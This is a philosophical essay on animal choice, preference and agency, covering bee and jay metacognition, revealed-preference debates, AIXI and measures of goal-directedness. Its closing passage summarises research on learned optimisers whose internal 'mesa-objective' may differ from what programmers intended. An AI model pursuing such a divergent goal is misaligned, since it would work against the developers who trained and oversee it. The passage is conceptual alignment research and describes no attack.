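The bees could have managed this without monitoring their certainty. Suppose the sugar is worth 1, the bitter liquid −2 and leaving 0, and a bee is right 90% of the time on easy trials, when the targets are far from the bar, and 55% on hard ones, when they are close. Landing is then worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 on average in easy trials and 0.55 − 0.9 = −0.35 in hard ones. A bee that has learned these averages for each kind of target will land on easy trials and leave on hard ones, without having learned anything about itself. Using the exit in a new task is some evidence against this explanation, but a bee could carry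 the same association over if the hard trials in both tasks looked alike.

Clint Perry replies in The Conversation's *What bees don't know can help them* that this explanation may be no simpler than uncertainty monitoring. It requires bees to tell hard trials from easy ones and treat them differently, and a bee's brain might compute uncertainty just as easily. He concludes that only studies of the brain can settle the matter. This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects uncertainty monitoring just because it sounds more sophisticated, but it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

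Behavioural tests can do somewhat better by removing the visible difference between hard and easy trials. In an experiment that Robert Hampton published in 2001, monkeys saw a picture and, after a delay, could either take a memory test on it or decline for a less attractive reward. They had to decide before the test appeared, so they couldn't see how hard it would be. They did better on tests they had chosen to take than on tests they had to take. Length of training also matters, because long training gives animals plenty of time to learn associations. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* points out that in the usual version of the task, animals typically need many hundreds of trials before they begin to opt out strategically.

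Loconsole and colleagues gave seven Eurasian jays a version with much less training. An experimenter hid a bird's favourite food under one of two red cups and shuffled them, either once or three to four times. The bird could then lift one red cup or a blue cup that always hid its second-favourite food. After several moves, three of the birds took the blue cup on more than 70% of trials, and they were right at least 80% of the time when they chose a red one. The other four took the blue cup less often, and their choices between the red cups were not significantly better than chance.

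The three successful jays might have known when they had lost track of the food. But they could also see how many times the cups moved, and might have learned to take the blue cup after a long shuffle. Their accuracy with the red cups doesn't rule this out. The blue cup was available on every test trial, so the birds never had to choose a red cup, and we can't tell whether they were accurate because they chose red on the trials they had followed or because they were just good at following cups.

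Even an animal that monitors its uncertainty need not represent itself as uncertain. The starlings' race suggests one way this could work. If leaving is a third response that always takes two seconds, the animal will leave whenever neither target triggers a faster response, which will happen more often when the targets are hard to tell apart. A more elaborate animal might have a signal that gets stronger as a memory gets weaker, and decline the test when the signal is strong. John Perry's point applies to that signal as it does to hunger, because the memory can only be the animal's own.

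### Predicting one's own hunger

Budaev and colleagues (2019), in *Decision-Making From the Animal Perspective*, defend a more complex account of animal choice, in which several "survival circuits", such as those for feeding and avoiding danger, compete for control of the animal. If the feeding circuit wins, it narrows the animal's attention to food. The animal then runs the same circuit again as a simulation to predict how hungry each available food would leave it, and takes the one with the lowest predicted hunger. For example, if its hunger is 6 and it predicts that a seed would lower it to 4 and a grub to 1, it takes the grub.

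Budaev and colleagues call this elementary self-awareness, which they define as the ability to assess one's own internal state and use it in decisions. Like Schulz, they argue that an animal would otherwise have to store too many fixed responses, and add that the number grows at least exponentially as situations become more varied. They test their ideas by simulating evolving populations of animals, and count increasingly adaptive behaviour as evidence for the design. A successful simulation shows that the design would work, but real animals might still not have it.

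The argument about stored responses is a good reason to think that some animals predict outcomes, but a much weaker reason to think that they represent themselves. The animal in the example predicts that hunger will fall to 1. It doesn't have to predict *whose* hunger will fall, just as the Z-landers don't have to say where it will rain. The animal is self-aware by Budaev and colleagues' definition, but it has only a bodily signal and a forecast of that signal.

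Most everyday choices don't need the forecast either. An animal about to eat can use its present hunger and what it knows about the foods, as in the formula for planning, though it has to learn what some foods are worth to it in that state through incentive learning. A forecast of need becomes useful when the animal will be in a different state by the time it gets what it chose. Suppose a peanut is worth 1 to a jay that has just eaten and will be worth 8 to it at dawn, and hiding the peanut subtracts 2 from that value. The jay will hide the peanut if it predicts its hunger at dawn, but not if it goes by its present hunger.

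### Storing food for a hunger not yet felt

A jay that hides a peanut when it is full might only be acting on an inherited urge to hide food, so experimenters need to make future needs differ from present ones in a way that natural selection couldn't have prepared the birds for. The experiment in which scrub jays stored food where they could expect it to be missing at breakfast was one attempt. Sérgio Correia, Anthony Dickinson and Nicola Clayton made another in 2007.

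All the birds ate their fill of one food, A, and then had a chance to store both A and another food, B. Before retrieving their stores, some birds ate their fill of B, so that they would now want A. At first, the birds mostly stored B, the food they wanted at the time. After a retrieval, the birds that would later be full of B shifted towards storing A, although they had just eaten their fill of it.

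This looks like a counterexample to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, which holds that only humans can act for a need they don't currently feel. The jay experiments did not persuade Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis, who had defended the hypothesis. One difficulty is that the birds changed what they stored only after a retrieval. Finding A when they wanted it could have rewarded them for having stored it, as a pellet rewards a rat for pressing a lever, though after a much longer delay.

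In 2023, Johanni Brea, Clayton and Wulfram Gerstner built a model based on this kind of explanation, with hunger signals, a memory for hidden food, and tendencies to store and retrieve that rewards strengthen. The model has no means of imagining the future, yet it reproduced the results of 28 experiments on food-storing birds. The behaviour may also be less reliable than the early studies suggested. In 2021, Piero Amodio and others, including Clayton, tested Eurasian jays in a setup where planning for the future and a simpler learned rule predicted different patterns of storing. The jays followed neither pattern and spread their food roughly evenly.

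These studies leave it open whether jays predict their future needs. A jay that stored the right food the first time, before any retrieval could reward it, would be much better evidence that they do. Even a jay that passed this test might not need to represent itself, although Loconsole and colleagues list jays' judgements about future events among abilities closely related to self-awareness. The jay could treat its appetite like the weather, as something that will change by morning and affect what food is worth. It could then plan using a model of how needs change, without representing the bird that has them.

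### An agent missing from its own world

An agent defined entirely in mathematics shows how far planning can go without a self-model. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as an ideal reinforcement learner, one that would learn to get as much reward as possible in any environment that a computer program could produce. At each step, AIXI sends an action to the environment and receives an observation and a reward. It scores every possible plan p for choosing its actions:

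score(p) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × R(p, q)

Each q is a program that could be the environment, and the sum includes every q that fits what AIXI has done and received so far. R(p, q) is the total reward that plan p would earn in that environment up to some fixed time. ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so a program two bits shorter than another gets four times the weight. AIXI takes the next action of the plan with the highest score.

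The objective is explicit, because R appears in the formula and determines every choice. AIXI does not appear in any of the environments it considers. Each q takes actions as input and returns observations and rewards, and the agent that chooses the actions is outside q. No q could contain an exact copy of AIXI anyway, because a computer can run every q, and no computer can run AIXI.

Suppose someone could nevertheless run AIXI on a computer, and one of its actions would drop an anvil on that computer. Some of the programs AIXI considers might describe the room, the computer and the falling anvil. But in all of them, AIXI keeps choosing actions and receiving rewards after the anvil lands, because the formula can't represent an end to the choosing. AIXI could expect low rewards from then on, but it couldn't represent its own destruction.

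Nobody can build AIXI, so it shows only what is possible in principle. That is enough to refute the claim that evaluating options by their future consequences requires a self-model, because AIXI does this evaluation and nothing else. A system can also have a self-model without evaluating options this way. For example, a printer that keeps a list of every printer in the building, including itself, and marks itself as jammed has a crude representation of itself as one thing among others, but it has no objective.

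## Having a preference and being disposed to act

A printer has no objective, but it is disposed to print whatever anyone sends it. Hardly anyone would say that it prefers printing to standing idle. Its disposition seems to differ from a rat's liking for sugar water, but it is hard to say how. Philosophers have tried to isolate the difference with imaginary cases in which someone has a disposition without a preference, or the reverse.

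### The man who turns on radios

In "Putting Rationality in its Place" (1993), Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't want to hear anything, and he has no further purpose in turning the radios on. Quinn was arguing against philosophers who think that being disposed to do something can by itself give a person a reason to do it. He thought a desire gives someone a reason only if they see something good in what they desire, and in the imagined state he sees nothing good in a radio being on.

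If Quinn is right, a disposition to act is not enough for favouring something. A dispositionalist, who thinks preferences are dispositions, can reply that a preference is a rich set of dispositions and that Quinn has described only one of the man's. If the man would pay $3 to turn on a radio but not $10, would ask a friend to do it if his hands were full, and would go out of his way for two radios but not for one, then he has an ordinary preference for a strange thing. But if he turns on any radio he sees, whatever he has to give up, and never does anything to bring a radio within reach, his behaviour is more like a tic.

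Biologists look for such sets of dispositions in animals. Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, says that mice and hermit crabs have preferences because their behaviour changes systematically with costs and benefits. Mice that must work for different kinds of water follow a well-defined demand curve, and crabs that get electric shocks are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one. A cocaine habit that stayed the same at any price would not count as a preference, although Guala notes that even addicts are rarely that indifferent to price. The reflex that makes a cockroach run from a gust of air presumably would not count either. Spurrett (2015) discusses this example, which he takes from Kim Sterelny, in *The Natural History of Desire*.

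This reply largely succeeds, because the radio case shows only that one isolated disposition is not a preference. But even *E. coli* trades off an attractant against a repellent, so a dispositionalist who requires only sensitivity to such trade-offs has to say that bacteria have preferences too.

### Creatures that care about the weather

Galen Strawson described the opposite case in *Mental Reality* (1994). His Weather Watchers are intelligent creatures rooted in the ground. They have sensations, thoughts and feelings, and they hope for some kinds of local weather and dread others. But they cannot act at all. Unlike a paralysed person, they have no machinery for acting and no disposition to act. Strawson concluded that desire is tied more closely to being pleased or disappointed than to action.

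One reply is that the Weather Watchers are disposed to act, because they would bring out the sun if they could. Similarly, a vase packed in foam is still fragile, because it would break if someone removed the foam and dropped it. This reasoning works for a paralysed person, but a Weather Watcher has no motor system to unblock. Someone would have to build one and connect it to the creature's hopes, and they could connect it so that the creature acted against those hopes, so any disposition to act would come from how the system was connected.

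A better reply is that the Weather Watchers have other dispositions, such as a disposition to feel glad when the sun comes out. This keeps preferences dispositional but gives up the claim Strawson was attacking, that they are dispositions *to act*. A dispositionalist could instead deny that the case is possible, arguing that nothing makes the creatures' inner state a hope for sun if it can never guide an action. Strawson assumes that something does. Whichever side is right, the case has little bearing on real animals, since natural selection is unlikely to produce and maintain a capacity for caring about things that uses energy but never affects what an animal does.

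Ordinary people, who can act, unlike Weather Watchers, also rank things they will never have the chance to choose. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, points out that a voter's preference about who wins an election helps explain the vote, although no single voter chooses the winner. In a game, a player has preferences among outcomes that only an opponent can bring about.

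### Preferences as choices

Such rankings are awkward for anyone who identifies preferences with choices. Samuelson's 1938 proposal is the usual model for this view, though historians dispute how much of a behaviourist he was. According to Guala, the phrase "revealed preference" does not appear in the 1938 article.

Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, separates the claim that economists should use only choices as evidence from the claim that preferences are nothing more than patterns in choice. The second claim applies only to "preference" as economists' technical term, so an economist who accepts it can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine to white and mean something about her state of mind.

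The best-known modern defence of relying on choices is Gul and Pesendorfer's *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). In a passage quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion (2015), they say that only a person's choices, not a physiological examination, can reveal how averse to risk the person is. They also argue that once other evidence has inspired a theory, that evidence no longer matters. If the theory predicts new choices, economists can test it by observing choices, and if it doesn't, it adds nothing.

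This would be persuasive if economists could observe every choice. In practice, as Beck explains, they fit a utility function to choices from some sets of options and use it to predict choices from others. Several functions may fit the observed choices equally well but give different predictions for the rest, and knowing the mechanism can help economists decide which to trust. The starlings and the locusts both preferred an option they had met when hungry. If the locusts simply smell the odour of that option more strongly, diluting it might remove their preference, whereas dimming the starlings' key should not remove theirs. Someone who knew only the animals' choices would have no reason to expect this difference. Their choices would still settle the question, but nobody has run that experiment, so the evidence about odour receptors is useful.

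### Preferences as evaluations that need beliefs

Daniel Hausman takes preferences to be "total subjective comparative evaluations". They are comparative because they rank alternatives, and subjective because they rank them as the agent understands them. They are total because they include everything the agent finds relevant except beliefs and constraints, which affect choice separately. An agent can still form a total ranking carelessly or partly on a whim.

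On this view, a preference causes a choice only together with beliefs. Guala gives an example that Hausman also uses. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli but believes that Vesuvio is closed, so he goes to Bella Napoli. Vincent believes that both are open and goes to Bella Napoli because he prefers it. They make the same choice with opposite preferences, so no one can tell from the choice alone what either of them prefers.

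Two rats could similarly press the same lever for different reasons. Suppose one likes pellets best and has learned that the left lever brings them. The other likes sugar water best and expects it from that lever, because the lever used to bring it. If both then eat their fill of pellets elsewhere, only the first should press less. The devaluation test can therefore separate what an animal wants from what it expects, as Hausman's account requires.

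Hausman also objects that if "David preferred *x*" meant only that David chose *x*, it could not explain why he chose it. Vredenburgh (2023), in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, replies that behavioural preferences can explain behaviour well when different mechanisms can produce the same preference. A shopper may buy the cheapest brand out of habit one week and after comparing prices the next. The fact that she reliably buys the cheapest explains both purchases better than the details of either. This seems right if the preference is a standing tendency, but a record of her past purchases would not explain them.

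Hausman now accepts that his account covers only human preferences, because Guala persuaded him that other animals, committees and robots can have preferences with a different basis. Spurrett offers a version that fits animals better, in which an agent has preferences if it produces and uses states that represent the expected values of outcomes or actions. These states need not be conscious or play a part in deliberation, and they may cover only part of an animal's life. For instance, an animal might have detailed preferences among foods but switch between feeding and other activities without using preferences.

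### Thoma's defence of revealed preference

Johanna Thoma (2020, *In defence of revealed preference theory*) thinks the argument from belief proves less than its supporters suppose. She accepts that an economist has to know which options agents think they have, which she calls a limited mentalism, but thinks that preferences can still be behavioural once the economist has described those options correctly. For example, as far as Tony knew, Vesuvio was not an option, so he did not choose Bella Napoli over it.

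Hausman replies that Tony and Vincent then no longer make the same choice, although an observer sees them do the same thing. He also questions Thoma's appeal to what people *would* choose. He argues that a hypothetical choice is a prediction rather than a choice, and that it is true only if the person is now disposed to choose that way if they believe the options are available. He counts such a disposition as a mental preference.

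Thoma also argues against the mentalists. *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* describes someone who drinks coffee one day because she prefers the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To treat her as consistent, a theorist has to describe her options in detail, as "tea before an important meeting", "coffee on a quiet day" and so on. But there is little evidence that people rank such detailed options before choosing, and when she chose coffee she may just have thought that she likes it.

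Hausman answers that people's choices are no more detailed than their desires, so the behaviourist has the same problem, and both sides have to treat consistency across situations as an idealisation. This is a fair answer, but the coffee drinker suggests another. She could store how much she likes each taste and how much she dislikes being nervous, then combine them when she chooses. The detailed ranking would follow from what she stores without being stored itself, just as the device with one number per food ranked raisins above oats without storing that ranking. Thoma's point therefore counts against stored rankings much more than against stored values.

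Thoma's other reasons for the behavioural view are that it keeps economics separate from psychology and lets one theory cover agents that decide by different processes. Beck replies that a mentalist can have these advantages too. Dietrich and List, for example, treat a preference as a state that plays a certain role in motivating action, and many different mechanisms could play that role.

### Preferences as dispositions with many mechanisms

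Guala rejects both camps. He takes a preference to be a disposition that depends on beliefs and can be produced by different mechanisms. In his example, Tony was once sick after eating pepperoni pizza and has since refused it three times. The first time he had a gut feeling of disgust, the second time he remembered being ill and decided against it, and the third time he refused out of habit. Guala thinks Tony had the same preference each time.

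The mechanism need not even be psychological. Suppose a hiring committee has three members, who rank the candidates like this:

| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smith | Jones | Brown |
| 2 | Brown | Smith | Jones |
| 3 | Jones | Brown | Smith |

If the committee votes on two candidates at a time, Smith beats Jones, Jones beats Brown, and Brown beats Smith, each by two votes to one. Every member's preferences are consistent, but the voting rule makes the committee's preferences circular. Making the committee consistent is therefore a matter of changing the rule rather than the members' psychology.

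Guala's account suits the range of choosers in biology better than its rivals, since it allows a bee swarm and a monkey to both have preferences without sharing a mechanism. But it leaves open whether those preferences are represented internally. Guala acknowledges the limits of dispositional explanations with Molière's joke about the doctor who says that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

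The pizza example also shows why the mechanism matters. Suppose Tony learns that the wine made him ill and the pepperoni was harmless. If he refused the pizza because of his memory, he should change his mind at once. If he refused out of disgust, the disgust might fade slowly, and if he refused out of habit, the habit might not change until he had eaten the pizza a few times. The three mechanisms give Tony the same preference only until something affects them differently. Guala partly grants this, since he says that knowing the mechanism usually helps economists describe the disposition correctly.

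### One choice, several motives

Amartya Sen made a related objection to revealed preference in "Rational Fools" (1977). He describes two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy protests, the second asks which apple he would have taken. "The smaller one, of course," the first boy says. The second replies that the first has nothing to complain about, since he got the smaller one.

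The joke depends on the assumption that a choice reveals what would please the chooser. The first boy would have taken the small apple out of politeness, while wanting the large one. Another boy might take the small apple because he isn't hungry, or because he would enjoy seeing his friend get the large one. The same choice can come from what Sen called sympathy, in which another person's welfare affects one's own, or from what he called commitment, in which someone acts on a principle even if doing so leaves them worse off.

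Hausman would include politeness in a total evaluation, on which the first boy prefers taking the small apple. This helps predict what the boy will do, but it doesn't explain why he is upset. To explain that, we need to know how he ranks the apples apart from politeness. The same difficulty arises with animals, even when no principles are involved. Suppose a low-ranking monkey leaves a grape and takes a piece of cucumber while a dominant monkey is watching. It may still like grapes better, and an experimenter could test this by removing the dominant monkey.

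### A tendency that no one wrote down

Whether an agent has a preference is a separate question from whether it stores one explicitly. The programmer's remark about the chess program and its queen, which Cummins later took up, comes from Daniel Dennett's 1977 review of Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought*. Fodor argued that thinking works on sentence-like representations in the head, and Dennett used the program as a counterexample.

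A program could tend to act in a certain way without storing that tendency. Suppose a chess program scores a position by counting the squares its pieces can reach, and looks only one move ahead. After both players have moved their king's pawn two squares, White's queen can reach 4 squares. From g4, it could reach 14. Moving a knight to c3 increases the number of squares it can reach from 2 to only 5. The program will therefore tend to bring out its queen early, although it contains no instruction to do so.

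The tendency is real, because it supports predictions about games that no one has played yet. An opponent who knows about it can prepare to attack the queen with less valuable pieces and gain time whenever it has to retreat. But the program has no line about queens that someone could delete to remove the tendency. The program would also behave differently from one that stored the instruction. If pawns blocked the board so that the queen gained few squares by moving, this program might leave it on its starting square, while a program with the stored instruction would still bring it out.

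Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that there is no mental causation without explicit representation. On his view, if a thought causes a move, the system must contain a representation with that content. The remark about the queen describes how the program's moves turn out, not a thought that causes them, so he saw no reason to expect the code to represent it. He also allowed that the rules for using representations can be built in rather than represented, as long as the system represents what the rules work on. The square-counting program meets this condition because it represents positions and scores.

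Dennett and Fodor can therefore agree that the program has the tendency and that no line of code states it. They disagree about whether a true and useful description of the program as thinking something is enough to make it a thought the program has. On Dennett's theory of the intentional stance, it is enough. Saying that a worm prefers *Comamonas* is useful in the same way as the programmer's remark, even if nothing in the worm represents the food's value. But saying that a rat stopped pressing *because* it no longer wanted pellets is a causal claim, and for such claims Fodor's standard seems right.

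Sterelny combines the two views. According to Spurrett's *The Natural History of Desire*, Sterelny thinks that talk of people's beliefs corresponds roughly to states inside them, but he doubts that there is "even a rough mapping" for preferences. On this view, an animal may explicitly represent where food is without explicitly representing what the food is worth. Spurrett, however, thinks that the case for belief carries over to preference.

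### Davidson's dog

Donald Davidson set a much higher standard, arguing in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982) that a creature without language has no thoughts. This would rule out beliefs and the preferences that work with them. He discussed Norman Malcolm's example of a dog that chases a cat towards an oak and barks up it, although the cat has swerved and climbed a maple. We would naturally say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Davidson asked whether the dog also thinks that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, if the oak is the oldest. He doubted that anything could settle this. He also doubted that a dog could have a belief about a tree without many general beliefs about trees.

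Davidson's other argument was that a believer must be able to be surprised. He took surprise to involve realising that one's earlier belief was false, and so to require the concept of belief. He thought a creature could have this concept only if it communicated in language, because communication gives speakers the idea of a shared world that their beliefs can get wrong.

The weakest step in Davidson's argument is the one from having beliefs to having the concept of belief. A dog has a stomach without having the concept of a stomach, and it is unclear why beliefs should be different. Animals also correct their expectations when events contradict them, and they could do so without having the concept of an expectation. Davidson would say this isn't surprise in his sense. If so, he and the animal researchers may agree about everything the animal does and disagree about which abilities should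 be called thought.

Animal research has a better answer to the question about the oak. An experimenter can find out how a rat classifies things by testing what its learning carries over to. If a rat that has become averse to banana pellets also presses the lever less for bacon pellets, it is treating them as the same kind of food. If it presses less only for banana, it represents the flavour as well. Such tests can't settle every question about content, and it may be a mistake to expect an exact English sentence for what a rat wants. But a rat can represent an outcome and its current worth without language, and Heyes and Dickinson's tests for belief and desire don't require language.

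### Three tests

Experiments can replace some of this argument about definitions by testing whether a single change in an outcome's worth shifts all the choices that involve it. Suppose a rat can get pellets by pressing a lever, pulling a chain or running down one arm of a maze, and then eats its fill of pellets somewhere else. If it uses one value for pellets and knows what each action brings, it should do all three less at the first opportunity. If it instead has a separate tendency to perform each action, each tendency should weaken only after the rat has performed that action and found the pellets unappealing.

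A joint shift favours Spurrett's view, and the structure Hausman describes in people, over the view that preferences are patterns of choice. A behaviourist can record the shift afterwards, but had no reason to expect it from the earlier choices. Guala's account allows either result. The shift can also be partial, as when a change in hunger at first altered how Balleine's rats treated the flap but not how they pressed the lever. The test can't be applied to the radio man, because he doesn't turn on radios to get any outcome.

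Another test is whether a ranking carries over to new pairings. Suppose an animal learns to choose A over B and, separately, C over D, and then faces B and C together for the first time. An animal that values every option on one scale can choose the better of the two. One with only a trained reaction to each pair has no basis for choosing, and learned action weights can favor the wrong option. The starlings that had learned about each option separately passed a test like this, while Palminteri's participants partly failed one.

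Success on this test suggests that the animal stores a value for each option rather than a collection of separate dispositions. It is less help in deciding between Hausman and Thoma, because economists on both sides want to predict new choices from old ones, and success shows only that such predictions are possible. Nor does it show that the animal compares values, since the starlings could succeed if each option triggered its own response and the faster response determined the choice. An animal that always approached the stronger smell would also pass, so the test is most informative when combined with one that changes how much an outcome is worth to the animal.

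The remaining test is whether a ranking can persist while the animal can't act on it. Devaluation experiments come close, since the animal can't reach the lever when the pellets lose their appeal. But a disposition can also persist when nothing triggers it, as a vase remains fragile in its packaging. Better evidence would have to come from recordings made while the animal can't act. Experimenters could find neurons that track the values of two juices when a monkey chooses freely, then record from them while the monkey sees both juices behind a barrier. They could then let it drink its fill of one juice and show it both behind the barrier again. If the neurons' response to that juice fell while the monkey still couldn't choose, and the fall predicted its choices once the barrier was gone, the ranking would have existed and changed without any choosing.

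That result would favour the view that a preference is an inner evaluation rather than a pattern in actual choices. Thoma could answer that the monkey's preference consisted in what it *would* have chosen, and Guala could say it consisted in a disposition. In that case the recordings would have identified the state that produces the disposition, and neither Thoma nor Guala rules out such a state. The recordings would not show that Strawson is right, because a monkey behind a barrier still has arms and a brain that can move them.

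## What models of agency require inside the agent

Whether recordings like these would help show that the monkey is an agent depends on the definition of agency. Some definitions concern only what a system does, while others require a stored objective inside it. Three of the choosers described so far illustrate the difference: an *E. coli* cell, which tumbles less as food becomes more concentrated; a rat that keeps pressing a lever out of habit after an experimenter has taught it, away from the lever, to dislike the pellets; and a rat that plans, and so presses less after the same treatment.

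### Agents as things we can predict by their goals

Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it will do by treating it as though it had them. He called this way of predicting the intentional stance and contrasted it with two others. From the physical stance, one starts from a thing's composition and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will do what its makers built it to do, as people do when they set an alarm clock. Someone playing chess against a computer can rarely use either, but can predict many of its moves by supposing that it wants to win and will choose sensible means.

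One can describe almost anything this way. Dennett's example was a lectern that stays put because it believes it is at the centre of the world and wants to remain there. He didn't count lecterns as believers, because we can predict what a lectern does just as well without the description.

The intentional stance works only a little better for *E. coli*. Supposing that the cell wants aspartate predicts roughly where it will end up, but so does the rule about tumbling. The rule also predicts that the cell will swim smoothly for a while in a uniformly richer solution, which we would not expect of something looking for food. A desire for pellets predicts what the habitual rat will do until the experimenter spoils them, and what the planning rat will do even afterwards, as long as the observer knows that the pellets now disgust it. The intentional stance therefore suits the planner best, but Dennett's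 account does not require the planner to contain a state that ranks pellets.

Tyler Burge argued in "Primitive Agency and Natural Norms" (2009) that agency begins before perception, belief or desire. In his sense, an organism acts when the whole organism does something coordinated that serves a function in its life. A paramecium acts when it swims by beating its cilia, but an animal's digestion is not an action, because it happens in only part of the animal. Both rats act when they press the lever. The bacterium's swimming seems to qualify too, although so few proteins control it that it is harder to distinguish the whole cell's activity from that of its parts.

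Burge, unlike Dennett, holds that whether something acts does not depend on how useful it is to describe it as an agent. Primitive agency also doesn't require a represented preference, and we can't infer anything about how a creature chooses from the fact that it is an agent in this sense.

### How much better a goal predicts than chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. They take a possible goal, work out how well it predicts a system's behaviour, and subtract how well random guessing would do. They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

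MEG(π) = max over π* of E_π [ Σ ( log π*(d | s) − log(1/k) ) ]

Here π is the policy the system actually follows, d is what it does at one decision, s is what it can observe, and k is the number of options. The sum runs over all its decisions, and E_π is the average over its actual behaviour. Each π* is a hypothetical policy for pursuing the goal that is as random as it can be while achieving a given level of success, and there is one for every level from the worst possible to the best. Including every level allows an incompetent system to count as pursuing a goal, and making the policies as random as possible avoids assuming anything about the system's behaviour except how well it does.

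In their simplest example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and sees cheese on the left or the right, each half the time. It gets a utility of 1 if it reaches the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose that it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The hypothetical policy that predicts it best also does so 80% of the time, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's moves is

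0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.

A coin toss gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's score. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moved at random would score 0.

One can read the score as strength of evidence. If the mouse goes to the cheese on eight trials out of ten, a policy that does so 80% of the time is about 6.9 times as likely as a coin to produce that exact sequence of moves. If it does so on all ten, a policy that always goes to the cheese is 1,024 times as likely as a coin to produce the sequence.

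A mouse that always moved away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its moves are as predictable from the goal as those of a mouse that always moved toward it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. The unsigned score can't distinguish a worm that consistently achieves its goal from one that consistently does the opposite.

Hitting a small target is better evidence of aim than hitting a large one, and the score reflects this. MacDermott and colleagues measured ideal policies for reaching a goal area in a simulated grid with a cliff along one edge. The score fell from 37.8 when the area was one square to 16.8 when it was three, then rose slightly to 18.9 when it was four.

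The measure depends heavily on which goals the observer considers. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing that. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the observer define goals only over outcomes, such as getting the cheese, and not over the system's own actions.

*E. coli* scores just above zero on this measure. The cell on a line in the earlier example spent 60% of its swimming time going towards the source. If we count its direction in each second as a separate decision, its score is about 0.02 per second. The two rats get the same score if they press equally often in ordinary sessions. Their behaviour differs only after someone spoils the pellets, and MEG covers only the situations in which the observer has measured behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and suggest that measuring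 a system's behaviour after deliberate changes to its surroundings might separate real goals from apparent ones.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) had already proposed a causal definition of agency that relies on deliberate changes. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly blocks the water effectively, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A profit-maximising firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

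Their main example is another mouse in the middle of three squares, this time on ice. It ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time and slips to the other side 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The mouse therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it sets off to the right, and 0.3 if it sets off to the left. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, a mouse that has had time to learn this should set off to the left. If the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose, the mouse should also set off to the left. A mouse that adapts to both changes is an agent by this definition.

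Experiments like this can also show what a system pursues. If the experimenter arranges for the mouse to get cheese equally often wherever it ends up, and the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues give a procedure that uses such tests to work out which variables a system controls and which it pursues for their own sake. The procedure doesn't require finding a stored objective, because it treats the objective as whatever the system's adaptations serve.

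Whether something counts as an agent depends heavily on what the system includes. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would keep switching it on in the cold, so a thermostat is not an agent. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they say that a policy a computer has learned is usually not an agent once training ends and the policy is fixed, but that the training process is.

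By this reasoning, a single *E. coli* cell is probably not an agent. Julius Adler found in 1969 that these bacteria swim towards some chemicals that they can't use as food. A cell would keep climbing a gradient of such a chemical even if this led it away from everything it could eat. It does adjust to the background concentration it senses, but it would adjust in the same way whether climbing the gradient helped or harmed it. If climbing stayed harmful for many generations, natural selection could favour cells that didn't climb. So the bacterium together with its evolution may be an agent in the way that the thermostat and its designers are.

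Whether the rats pass depends on how long they have to adapt. In Kenton and colleagues' example, the mouse can learn about the ice and the cheese over many repeated trials. Given as many trials, a rat that had only a policy learner's weights would also pass, because its weights would shift once pressing stopped being rewarding. The planning rat, by contrast, would change without any further presses. A habit that followed only Miller and colleagues' repetition rule would never adapt by itself, because that rule does not depend on reward. The causal definition therefore requires that consequences can correct the system, but not that the system records what those consequences are worth.

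MacDermott and colleagues object that the procedure's answer depends on how someone draws the causal model. It finds an agent if the model has separate variables for the rules that govern the mouse and its surroundings, but not if the same facts appear without those variables. Kenton and colleagues themselves accept the related point that what counts as a decision or an objective depends on the variables in the model. In their analysis, an actor-critic system contains two agents, because the actor pursues high scores from the critic and the critic pursues accurate predictions. In a less detailed model, the same system is one agent pursuing reward.

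This counts against using the procedure to settle what is an agent, but it is a weaker objection to the experiments, because whether a mouse changes direction when the ice changes does not depend on how one draws the diagram.

### A stored objective and a search

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, require much more. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. Whether it does this depends on the algorithm it runs, so its behaviour alone isn't enough to tell. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did all the searching.

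They wanted this condition because they were worried about what training might produce. Training a neural network is itself a search through possible settings of the network for one that does well on an objective that programmers chose. The trained network may contain no objective at all, or it may be an optimiser with its own objective, which they call a mesa-objective and which may differ from the programmers'.

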